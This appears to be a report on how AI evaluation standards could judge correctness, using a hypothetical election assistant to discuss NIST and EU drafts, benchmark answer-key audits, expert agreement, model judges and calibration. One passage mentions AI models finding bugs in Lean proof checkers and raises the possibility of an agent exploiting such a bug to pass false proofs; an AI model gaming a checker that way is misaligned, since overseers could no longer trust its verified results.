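*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026) is meant for outside evaluators. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It builds on AI 800-2 and gives more specific advice. For example, the network recommends that evaluators compare automatic marking with human judgements on a representative sample before trusting it. The network also warns that deciding to automate can push evaluators to measure whatever a machine can easily score instead of what they wanted to measure.

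Its advice on fair comparisons is that the marking rules should be the same for every system, but the wording of the prompts and the settings may differ depending on the purpose. An election office choosing between two assistants would ask both the same questions in voters' own words. A researcher testing the most each model could do might adjust the prompts for each one, and would then have to record every change and its effect on the results.

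The document excludes much of what a certificate for the voting assistant would need. It covers existing tests but not how to build new ones, and the office would probably have to write its own questions about local rules. It also leaves out attempts to make a system misbehave, most of the problems specific to testing agents, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It doesn't cover how to interpret results either, so an evaluator who followed all its advice and got a score of 92% would have no guidance on whether that was good enough.

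#### Names and status

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which produced AI 800-2, has a new name, which matters to anyone looking for later versions of the American drafts. The new official name is the title of its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Dinner (2026), in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*, describes an executive order from President Trump that renames artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI. By 12 October the new name had appeared in the press, for example in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

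The numbering has changed too. NIST's list of its publication series indicates that the AI 800 series began when the centre was the US AI Safety Institute. But NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), an announcement from 24 November, presents a new draft as SP 2400-801. The draft concerns uplift, the extent to which AI improves a person's ability to carry out a task, and is open for comment until 22 February 2027. The news NIST had listed by early December includes neither a final version of AI 800-2 nor a new number for it. Either may exist, but the January text is best treated as a draft.

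The general testing standard has moved slowly, even though it leaves out technical detail and was designed to keep up with a fast-changing field. A year after publishing the outline, NIST still listed the standard at that stage on its project page, while a companion standard on documentation had reached a full public draft.

### Article 15 and the European drafts

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. They must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and protect it against attacks such as tampering with the training data.

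The article sets no minimum score. A provider that declared 84% accuracy would meet the duty to declare it, but would still have to show that 84% was appropriate for the system's purpose. A standard could explain how to measure accuracy and how to justify a limit. The voting assistant would probably not count as high-risk, because the Act's list covers AI intended to influence how people vote, not AI that explains the procedure. The election office could still ask its supplier to follow the same standards.

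Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. This includes written procedures for testing before, during and after development, and for monitoring the product once it is on the market. Portail Qualité listed the corresponding standard, EN 18286, as published in July 2026. The standard gives a presumption of conformity only once it is cited in the Official Journal.

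The draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, is less advanced. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), an entry from Serbia's national standards body, ISS, describes high-level requirements for all sectors and a method for adapting them to specific stakeholders, domains or applications. This resembles the general layer in Bisconti and Galisai's scheme. The national comment period ended on 6 January 2026.

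The two national bodies disagree about what prEN 18229-2 covers. Luxembourg's July data sheet lists that number as a part on transparency, and its list of major drafts has no part on accuracy and robustness. The committee may have split and renumbered the drafts after the comments, but neither body explains the difference. A supplier should therefore check the draft's title as well as its number before claiming to follow it.

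EN 18286 was published first, which fits the view that committees agree more easily on how to run an organisation than on how to measure a system. This is only one comparison, and other factors may have delayed the accuracy draft. ISO/IEC 23282, which covers methods for evaluating the accuracy of systems that process human language, may be more relevant to the voting assistant, but it was still under development in July.

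The dates for high-risk duties are also unsettled. The Act originally applied most of these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the standards were late. The duties would then apply by 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Providers should check the current text of the Act before relying on these dates.

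| Document | Subject | Latest status found |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Managing AI in an organisation | Published in 2023 |
| EN 18286 | Quality management under the AI Act | Published by July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness, in the Serbian listing | Draft in January 2026 |
| NIST's testing standard | General framework for TEVV | Outline in July 2026 |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests | Draft from January 2026 |
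| NIST AI 200-2 | TEVV-Athlon framework | Draft from August 2026 |
| NIST SP 2400-801 | Effect of AI on what people can do | Draft from November 2026 |

### When a careful process approves a bad system

The supplier with the 80% target illustrates the main objection to process standards. It followed every step and still approved an assistant that would mislead thousands of voters. Drawing on a career in technology risk, Marks similarly describes organisations that become very good at showing they completed an assessment without showing they assessed the right risk.

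The National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other civil-society organisations raised this objection to AI 800-2 in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The letter describes applying the draft to language models that recommend homes, to test whether they steered buyers towards different areas by race. The most important decisions came at the start, when the testers defined what to measure, and the groups concluded that "even a well-executed evaluation can miss the harms that matter most". People who checked the raw data also found invented content and faulty prompts that the automatic scoring had missed. The letter gives no figures, so it shows how such failures can happen but not how often they do.

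The groups want to keep the process but ask NIST to add stricter requirements for high-stakes fields such as housing, lending and employment. These would include tests for discrimination, separate results for legally protected groups and monitoring after release. The groups also want advice on what to do when a test reveals harm, because a report doesn't protect anyone unless someone has to act on it.

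Industry groups mostly welcomed the flexibility of NIST's testing outline. TechNet (2025), a network of technology executives, praised it for not prescribing methods, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) emphasised voluntary standards. Both also asked for continuous monitoring, a common severity scale for faults and sector-specific examples. All eight of the Chamber's recommendations appear in TechNet's letter of the same date, some in nearly the same words, so the two letters shouldn't count as independent support.

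TechNet went further and asked for a library of mathematically defined metrics, because stating that a model should be "robust" or "fair" is not enough. It wants buyers to be able to compare suppliers, but it also wants organisations to choose metrics from the library to suit their own circumstances and tolerance for risk. These aims conflict, because suppliers that choose different metrics will still be hard to compare.

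Hugging Face (2025), a company that hosts AI models and datasets, also praised the outline's framework approach, but asked for accepted thresholds for the quality of the measurement itself, including agreement between the people marking the answers. A general standard could probably contain some limits of this kind, because a test is useless in any sector if its markers can't agree on what counts as a wrong deadline. The tolerable number of wrong deadlines, however, depends on what happens to the voter.

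Process standards also depend on records that outsiders can inspect. BSA (2025), a software trade association, asked NIST to protect sensitive proprietary information in its companion standard on documentation. Suppliers have legitimate secrets, but an election office can't judge a process if the supplier keeps the test questions, failures and reasons for approval to itself. An independent auditor could see the confidential records and publish the conclusions, but the standard would have to require the auditor to examine the results as well as the paperwork.

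Defenders of process standards can reply that the limits belong in sector profiles. If the election profile required at least 95% of answers to be correct, the supplier's 84% would fail however good its records were. Princeton University made a similar recommendation to NIST, citing aircraft certification, where a system's reliability target depends on how serious its failure would be. The defenders' reply is strong, but in making it they accept that a process alone is not enough to justify confidence in a product. Until a sector writes its profile, the supplier can still choose its own target.

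Monitoring is the other part of the reply, because it can reveal errors that pre-release tests missed. Suppose the assistant normally gets 5% of answers wrong and staff check 200 randomly chosen conversations a week, so they expect to find about ten errors. If they investigate whenever they find 18 or more, chance alone would trigger an investigation about one week in 80. If an update raised the error rate to 15%, they would have a better than 99% chance of noticing in the first week.

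Smaller changes are harder to catch. If the rate rose to 7%, the staff would have only about a one-in-six chance each week of finding 18 errors, so they would take six weeks on average to notice the change. With 10,000 conversations a week, about 1,200 more voters would get wrong answers in that time, and the election might be over. Checking more conversations would shorten the delay, but it would not help voters who had already lost their vote by acting on a wrong deadline.

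Monitoring also brings practical difficulties, which NIST covered in a separate report in March 2026. NFHA found one such difficulty in its housing test, which used a language model to mark the answers. If the model's provider withdraws it, the tester has to find a replacement, and a change in the error rate might then come from the new marker instead of the system being tested. The election office could have its own staff mark the answers, but they would need a rule for whether a true answer that leaves out an exception counts as one of the 18 errors.

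## Who decides whether a generated answer is correct

A rule for incomplete answers matters for all four approaches, because a score, a definition, a consistency figure and a monitoring alarm each depend on someone deciding which answers are right.

Software testers compare a program's output in each test with an expected result, and they call the source of that result a test oracle. For a payroll program, an accountant can supply the expected result by working out the right payslip by hand. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) gives compilers, simulators and search engines as examples of programs for which an oracle may not exist or may be impractical to use. This is the test oracle problem, and engineers often call such programs "untestable".

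Partial oracles check some outputs without a full set of right answers. *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) names two influential kinds, differential and metamorphic testing. In differential testing, the tester gives two programs the same input and investigates any difference in their outputs. In metamorphic testing, the tester changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. For example, the voting assistant's advice should stay the same if the tester changes a voter's name, but it should change if the tester moves the voter's eighteenth birthday from the day before the election to the day after. An assistant could pass both of these checks and still give everyone the same wrong deadline.

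Much of the research on oracles also assumes that each system has a single true oracle. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) rejects this assumption because expectations may differ from one engineer or user to another.

A standard can specify any of several oracles, or ways of deciding whether an answer is correct. Roughly from strongest to weakest, these are a computer-checked proof, tests that run the output, a short answer key, expert judgement and a language model's judgement. Some questions have no agreed answer.

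### Proofs that a computer checks

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. No referee could read that much, but the Lean community certified the proof the next day.

The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the grounds for accepting the proof in Alpöge's code. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, and dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem the code proves is exactly the vetted statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. A standard could require the same checks in almost the same words.

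Lean can check a proof, but a person who knows what the theorem should mean has to check that it is stated correctly. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles but is false. The real theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The flawed version uses natural numbers, which include zero in Lean, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Nobody could prove this version, so the mistake would come to light. A misstatement that is true but weaker than the intended theorem is more dangerous, because its proof would pass every automatic check.

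The code can also prove less than the paper it accompanies. OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code in October 2026, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved every paper's main theorem, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might assume it did.

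Checking a statement can be a large job in itself. The formal classification theorem for finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who had carefully checked the hardest ones. The Riemann hypothesis was easier to check because *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already described a formal statement of it in Lean's main library, so nobody could have adjusted that statement to suit the later proof. A standard could copy this safeguard by requiring the specification to be final before testing starts.

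The checking software can have faults too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in the bugs people found in Lean's core checker and competing checkers during 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Breitner responded by building a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked to, but using several independent checkers is a sensible precaution.

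Very few of the voting assistant's tasks have this form. A programmer could prove that a routine correctly counts back 15 days from the election, but a lawyer would still have to confirm that the law means calendar days rather than working days.

### Running code and matching short answers

When a model writes software, testers can run the software. A standard could require the tests to cover everything in the task description and nothing else. It could also require a second engineer to write a different correct solution, to check that the tests accept it.

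SWE-bench Verified shows why those requirements would be useful. Three experts reviewed each of its 500 programming tasks, which come from open-source projects, before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each of these tasks, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests look for a function called "get_annotation", but the task description never mentions that name, so a correct program that uses another name fails. The faulty tasks make up at least 16% of the set, and nobody audited the other 362.

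OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspect. AI agents supervised by humans then judged 27.4% of the full set broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 34.1% broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

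The best models nevertheless passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% were broken, working tasks could account for only 70%, so these models must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the total. Some tests accepted incomplete fixes, so a faulty test can raise a score as well as lower it. In other cases, a model may have guessed an unstated requirement or seen the original solution in its training data.

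A short answer key suits questions such as "When do the polls close?". The marking program has to treat "8 p.m." and "20:00" as the same answer, and such matching can be difficult. The reference answer to one physics problem in PHYBench was (√6/18)P, and the marking program gave no credit for the equivalent P/(3√6). The key can also be a range, as in the cargo-deck test by Albertini and colleagues. A standard could require a list of acceptable equivalents, a dated source for each entry and a procedure for correcting mistakes.

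### What audits of answer keys have found

The PHYBench example comes from *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), for which physicists audited six physics benchmarks. The paper traces 308 apparent errors by AI models to their causes. In 194 cases the question or the reference answer was faulty, and in another 95 the marking program had rejected a correct answer. Only 19 were real mistakes.

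After the physicists had corrected the marking and repaired or removed faulty questions, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose sharply.

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |

The rise on HLE-Physics is the hardest to interpret. The physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, and removed 86 as faulty. Removing 86 failures from 202 questions would by itself raise a score from 47.3% to about 82%. The removals may all be justified, but reviewing only failed questions misses those where a wrong answer matched a wrong key.

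The CMT-Benchmark result, on condensed matter theory, is stronger evidence. For this benchmark, the physicists checked questions whether or not the model had failed them, repaired 29, removed only one, and used the same marking program before and after the corrections. The score still rose by 26 points. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6-Sol went from last to first of three models, but all three corrected scores were between 87% and 91%, too close to rank the models on 87 questions.

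HLE-Physics is part of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions in many subjects. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500. Outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution separately, several AI models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. They approved 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some repairs affected only the worked solution, so not all 1,143 repaired questions had wrong answers. Ansari and colleagues cite a narrower audit by FutureHouse, a research organisation, which estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely to be wrong.

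With the revised version, models' scores rose by roughly 8 to 11 percentage points and the measured errors in their stated confidence shrank, but their overall ranking didn't change. On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52% and from third place to first. The auditors work for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models in the comparison, but Qwen's gain was about the same as its rivals'.

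Other audits also found different effects on rankings. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) corrected part of a test of turning questions into database queries. Scores changed by −7% to +31% in relative terms, and some systems moved up or down nine places. In *KnowVis* (2026), a test of image generators, correcting the errors of an automatic marker moved none of the five models by more than one place. Even when rankings hold, marking errors can affect a standard with an acceptance threshold, because a shift of eight points can turn a fail into a pass.

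A faulty answer key can also make a system look better than it is. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong in a collection of scanned documents that models sort by type. A model that scores 98.8% disagrees with only 1.2% of the labels, so if the test pages have the same error rate as the whole collection, the model must be reproducing nearly nine-tenths of the wrong labels. About 35% of the test pages had a near-duplicate in the training data, which may explain how the model reproduces these errors.

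#### Finding the errors without rechecking everything

Auditors can use statistics to narrow down which questions to check for labeling errors. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used models' patterns of right and wrong answers to flag suspicious questions. Of the flagged questions, 81% had wrong labels or subjective answers, compared with 3% of the rest. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), a panel of models picked out 363 doubtful labels in a test of which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. The correction changed 211 of these labels, and GPT-5.5 gained 190 marks and lost 5 as a result.

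Using models to choose what people check finds mistakes that models disagree with but misses those that models share, so the corrections tend to raise the models' scores. The number of errors also depends on who judges them. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) used AI models to check a widely used set of human preferences between pairs of chatbot replies. One model judged 191 labels wrong, but at least two of three models agreed on only 118, and all three on 38.

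For the voting test, the election office could also check the answer key by having lawyers answer 300 randomly chosen questions without seeing it. If comparing their answers with the key reveals no mistakes in the key, the office can claim at 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of its entries are wrong.

### Checking a long answer claim by claim

Many answers are too long for a key. A voter might tell the assistant on 20 October that they moved to a new flat in the same county last week, and ask whether they can still vote. Suppose it gives this answer:

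> Online registration closed on 5 October. To vote in person, you need photo identification. Polling stations are open from 7 a.m. to 8 p.m. on 3 November. Postal ballots must arrive by 8 p.m. that day.

In claim-by-claim checking, a marker splits the text into statements that are each true or false, then rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "that day" with the date. The marker then looks for a passage in an approved source that supports or contradicts each statement. The score is the share of statements that the sources support.

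In this invented case, the office's leaflet dates from the spring, but the law changed in the summer to accept a bank statement as identification.

| Claim | Spring leaflet | Current law |
|---|---|---|
| Online registration closed on 5 October | Supported | Supported |
| Voting in person requires photo identification | Supported | Contradicted |
| Polling stations open at 7 a.m. on 3 November | Supported | Supported |
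| Polling stations close at 8 p.m. on 3 November | Supported | Supported |
| Postal ballots must arrive by 8 p.m. on 3 November | Supported | Supported |
| **Score** | **100%** | **80%** |

A standard would therefore have to name the approved sources and their dates. It would also need a rule for splitting an answer into claims. Under the current law, the score is 75% if the marker treats the opening hours as one claim, and 83% if the marker adds a separate claim for the date. The standard would also have to state whether a claim counts as wrong when the marker finds no evidence for or against it.

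The score doesn't measure omissions. Suppose that people who have moved within the county can update their address at the polling station on election day, but the answer leaves this out. Its first sentence, though true, gives a deadline that has passed, so the voter may well conclude that they can't vote. The assistant could also raise its score from 80% to 90%, without helping anyone, by adding five true sentences about parking and queues.

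Measuring omissions requires a second list, of what this voter needs to know. Here it might include the right to update an address, the accepted kinds of identification and the opening hours. The answer gets only the hours right, so it covers one of the three points. The definition that the office considered earlier allows no false statements and no missing conditions that affect the voter, so under that definition the answer is wrong. But an expert has to draw up the list for each question, and two experts may draw up different lists.

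### How to measure agreement between experts

When experts mark answers, a laboratory needs to know how often they agree. Suppose two election lawyers each mark the same 100 answers.

| | Lawyer B: right | Lawyer B: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer A: right | 84 | 6 |
| Lawyer A: wrong | 6 | 4 |

They agree on 88 answers, which sounds good. But each lawyer marks 90% of answers as right, so they would often agree even if they marked at random. The chance that both would mark an answer right is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and the chance that both would mark it wrong is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. That makes 82% agreement by chance alone. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the markers cover:

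kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The lawyers agreed on 88% of the answers, but they would be expected to agree on 82% by chance. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If each lawyer had marked half the answers wrong and they had still agreed on 88%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa would have been 0.76.

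The low kappa reflects a real problem, because each lawyer marks ten answers wrong, but only four of them are the same. Yet both lawyers would report a score of 90%. Kappa shows whether two markers find the same errors, but not whether two laboratories would reach the same verdict. A standard should require measures of both, along with the four counts in the table.

The right agreement statistic depends on how the marking is organised. Caban points out that Cohen's kappa is for two fixed markers who both mark every item. Fleiss' kappa allows a changing panel as long as each item gets the same number of marks, and Krippendorff's alpha also works with missing marks and with scales such as 1 to 5. Many researchers describe a kappa above 0.6 as "substantial", following a convention from behavioural science. Caban argues that this convention has no special authority for AI, and proposes a minimum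 alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety and 0.80 for scores used to decide whether a system goes into use.

The 0.80 limit is very hard to meet when errors are rare. If each lawyer marks 99% of answers as right, chance agreement is 98%, and they can disagree on no more than about 4 answers in 1,000 to meet the limit. A laboratory could make the figure more informative by checking the markers on a set with more answers that are likely to be wrong.

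Even perfect agreement doesn't make the marks valid, since two lawyers who both rely on the spring leaflet would make the same mistake.

### Language models as markers

Experts are slow and expensive, so many testers use a model judge, a language model that marks another model's outputs. Testers usually validate a model judge by measuring how closely its marks agree with experts' marks, then comparing that with how closely the experts agree with each other.

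In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests models for undesirable behaviour, six people each marked 30 responses. Pairs of people agreed 88.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76. The judge agreed with people almost as often, 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. Neither level of agreement would meet Caban's threshold for deciding whether a system goes into use. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 medical studies, in which judges agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. Ten of the studies reported kappa, with a median of 0.78.

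A judge can agree with experts on most answers and still be useless. If experts mark 950 of 1,000 answers correct, a judge that passes every answer agrees with them 95% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is zero. A standard should therefore set separate limits on how many wrong answers a judge may pass and how many right answers it may fail.

Agreeing with experts as often as they agree with each other is also a weaker result than it seems. Suppose two experts mark answers as correct or incorrect, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They would agree with each other 68% of the time. A perfect judge would agree with each of them 80% of the time, so a judge that agrees with them 68% of the time is no better than another fallible expert. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas, and the average correlation between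 their scores was 0.57. GPT-6 Astra's correlation with the experts was 0.59. If each expert's scores were a shared view plus independent noise, a judge that captured the shared view perfectly would have a correlation of about 0.75 with each expert.

In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared ten pairs of research reports. Two experts picked the same report only 58% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. A model judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, but with so few pairs the 95% interval runs from 54% to 80%. That range includes 58%, so the data don't show that the judge agrees with experts more often than they agree with each other.

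Agreement also depends on what the judge is marking. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three judges with a human consensus on responses to users who showed signs of psychosis. The judges' kappas ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, and a majority vote of all three reached 0.74, no better than the best judge alone. Kappa varied much more by criterion, from 0.34 for "Embellishes" to 0.97 for "No Referral". It is probably easier to see whether a response refers someone to help than whether it embellishes a delusion. A judge of the voting assistant could similarly mark dates very well and misleading emphasis poorly, and an average across criteria would not show the difference.

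#### Bias in model judges

RAND, an American research organisation, lists bias, low robustness and poor agreement with experts among the problems with model judges, particularly in specialised scientific fields. Model judges can favour longer answers, the first of two answers, and text from their own model family. Land found that reward models, which score answers during the training of chatbots, were better at judging style than factual knowledge. Caban notes that judges can also be less accurate for some dialects, which would matter to an office that serves the whole public.

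A laboratory can test for each bias directly. To measure the effect of position, it shows the judge every pair of answers in both orders. If the judge picks whichever answer comes first in 15 of 100 pairs, position decided those 15 verdicts. This bias disappears if the judge marks one answer at a time, as it would for the voting test.

To test whether a judge gives longer answers higher marks, the laboratory can add true but irrelevant sentences to a set of answers and check that the marks don't rise. To test whether a judge gives higher marks to answers from its own model family, the laboratory can compare its marks for answers from different models that experts consider equally good. A standard could also forbid a supplier from using a judge built on the same model as its product, since both may make the same mistake about identification rules.

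The laboratory has to repeat these checks whenever the judge or the marking guide changes.

### Questions on which experts disagree

Discussion can resolve disagreements that come from carelessness or a vague marking guide, but others remain after qualified people have seen the same evidence. Zhai and colleagues classed 689 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as uncertain. Experts still disagreed about some of them, and others depended on unusual assumptions or on knowledge that the reviewers lacked.

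A model judge can seem much better or worse depending on how a standard combines experts' views. In one study that *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* covers, the judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%. Relying on a single expert avoids this ambiguity but may teach the judge one person's opinions. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared model judges with one legal expert on 30 documents about human rights cases. Most reached only fair agreement with the expert, even when given examples of the expert's explanations, and the sample was too small for these results to be reliable.

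Suppose election lawyers disagree about whether a student card from a public university counts as "a card issued by a public body" under the identification law. A standard could leave such questions out. If 100 of 1,000 questions are disputed and the assistant gets 92% of the other 900 right, its score on the full set could be anywhere from 82.8% to 92.8%. The laboratory should at least report how many questions it left out, because voters will still ask them.

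A majority vote among experts would give each question an answer, but a voter who relied on an answer that experts backed two to one could still be turned away at the polling station. A better standard for such questions would count an answer as correct if it explains that the rule is disputed and tells the voter which other document is certain to be accepted. Experts who disagree about the law may still agree on that advice. This wouldn't work for a question that requires a choice, such as which of two disputed legal interpretations is better, because a standard has no good reason to call either choice correct.

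### Cheap checks or a fixed expert procedure

One view is that a standard can cover correctness only where checking is inexpensive. Anyone can rerun a proof checker or a set of software tests and get the same result, so a supplier can't easily dispute the result and a buyer doesn't need to trust the laboratory. Expert marking is harder to repeat, and the laboratory may not be able to afford enough of it to detect rare errors.

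The opposing view is that a fixed expert procedure is enough. A standard could specify the number of markers and their qualifications, the approved sources, the marking guide and what happens when markers disagree. "Correct" would then mean "accepted under this procedure". Defenders of this view can point out that the easier checks also depend on expert judgement, since someone had to vet the statement of the Riemann hypothesis and decide what the software tests should accept.

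The audits are evidence against a simple version of either view. SWE-bench Verified was cheap to run but rejected correct programs, even though three experts had reviewed each task under a fixed procedure. Cases seem to be easier when people can appeal to an authority outside the test, such as the text of an electoral law, and correct the answer key when it is wrong. By that measure, the voting assistant's deadlines and opening hours are suitable for a standard now. Whether an answer includes every condition that matters to a particular voter is less certain, and disputed rules need separate treatment.

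A trial between laboratories could settle much of this. Ten panels that had no contact with each other would mark the same 1,000 saved answers under the same written procedure. The organisers would hide 59 answers with known errors among the 1,000. A panel that caught all 59 could claim with 95% confidence that it catches at least 95% of such errors, though natural errors may be harder to spot than planted ones. The organisers would report deadlines, missing conditions and disputed rules separately.

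The two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro are a rough version of such a trial, though they followed different procedures. They covered the same flagged tasks, but their estimates of how much of the benchmark was broken differed by nearly seven percentage points. If ten panels using a single procedure differed that much on missing conditions, the same assistant would pass or fail a 90% limit depending on which panel marked it. If the panels' scores fell within a point of each other and the panels caught the planted errors, the expense of checking would be no reason to leave those conditions out of a standard.

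## How stated confidence is compared with outcomes

If the panels can agree on which answers are right, the election office can ask the assistant to show a percentage beside each answer, such as "90% sure". This would be more useful than a high score because voters and staff would know which answers to check. A standard that relies on those percentages needs a way to compare them with the panels' marks.

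Suppose a laboratory tests an assistant that states either 90% or 60% confidence in each of its 100 answers. It gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, and 48 of those are right. It gives the other 40 at 60%, and 26 of those are right. In total, 74 answers are right.

### What calibration means

A system is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence p that it states:

P(answer is right | stated confidence = p) = p

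The vertical bar means "given that". This is the definition that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use.

Calibration is a property of groups of answers and implies nothing about any single one, as Brom and Weigang (2026) emphasise in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*. If an assistant gives a voter the wrong deadline and marks it "90% sure", the voter can fairly complain about the answer, but the error doesn't show that the percentage was wrong, as it would if the assistant had claimed 100%. A calibrated assistant gets one in ten of its 90% answers wrong, and one that got them all right would be underconfident.

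Testers often draw a reliability diagram, with stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal. The answers the assistant gives with 90% confidence are right 80% of the time, so their point is below the diagonal, which shows overconfidence. Its answers with 60% confidence are right 65% of the time, so their point is slightly above the diagonal. The diagram doesn't show how many answers each point represents, so a test report should print the counts next to it.

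### Calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers × |accuracy − average confidence|)

For the assistant, this is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.08. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) also reports a signed gap, which is average confidence minus overall accuracy. Here it is 0.78 − 0.74, or +0.04. A positive gap means the assistant is overconfident on balance. The gap is smaller than 0.08 because the underconfidence at 60% cancels part of the overconfidence at 90%.

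The Brier score works on individual answers instead of groups. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed it for weather forecasts because, under other scoring schemes, forecasters could score better by forecasting something they didn't believe. In its usual modern form, each answer counts as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and the score is the average squared difference between that number and the stated confidence, with zero being a perfect score.

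| Answers | Number | Squared difference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% confident, right | 48 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| 90% confident, wrong | 12 | 0.81 | 9.72 |
| 60% confident, right | 26 | 0.16 | 4.16 |
| 60% confident, wrong | 14 | 0.36 | 5.04 |
| All | 100 | | 19.40 |

Dividing 19.40 by 100 gives a Brier score of 0.194. Brier's original formula added the errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the result to 0.388, so a standard has to state which version it uses.

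In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + base-rate term

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, shows that miscalibration and resolution are each the difference between two scores, and that the base-rate term is itself a score. Suppose someone replaces the assistant's stated confidence in each group of answers with that group's accuracy, so that 90% becomes 80% and 60% becomes 65%. The Brier score falls from 0.194 to 0.187, and the difference of 0.007 is the miscalibration. A system that gave every answer a confidence of 74%, the overall accuracy, would score 0.74 × 0.26, or 0.1924, which is the base-rate term. The relabelled assistant scores 0.0054 lower, which is better, and this difference is the resolution, the benefit of separating safer answers from riskier ones. Miscalibration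 minus resolution plus the base-rate term is 0.007 − 0.0054 + 0.1924, or 0.194, the original score.

The three parts add up exactly only when every answer in a group has the same stated confidence. Siegert explains that a remainder appears if a laboratory groups answers stated at 81% and 89% confidence and uses their average.

### A system that says 74% every time

The system that always states 74% would score better than the assistant on both measures. Its calibration error is zero, and its Brier score of 0.1924 is slightly lower than the assistant's 0.194. But if staff had time to check only some of the answers, its percentages would not help them choose which ones.

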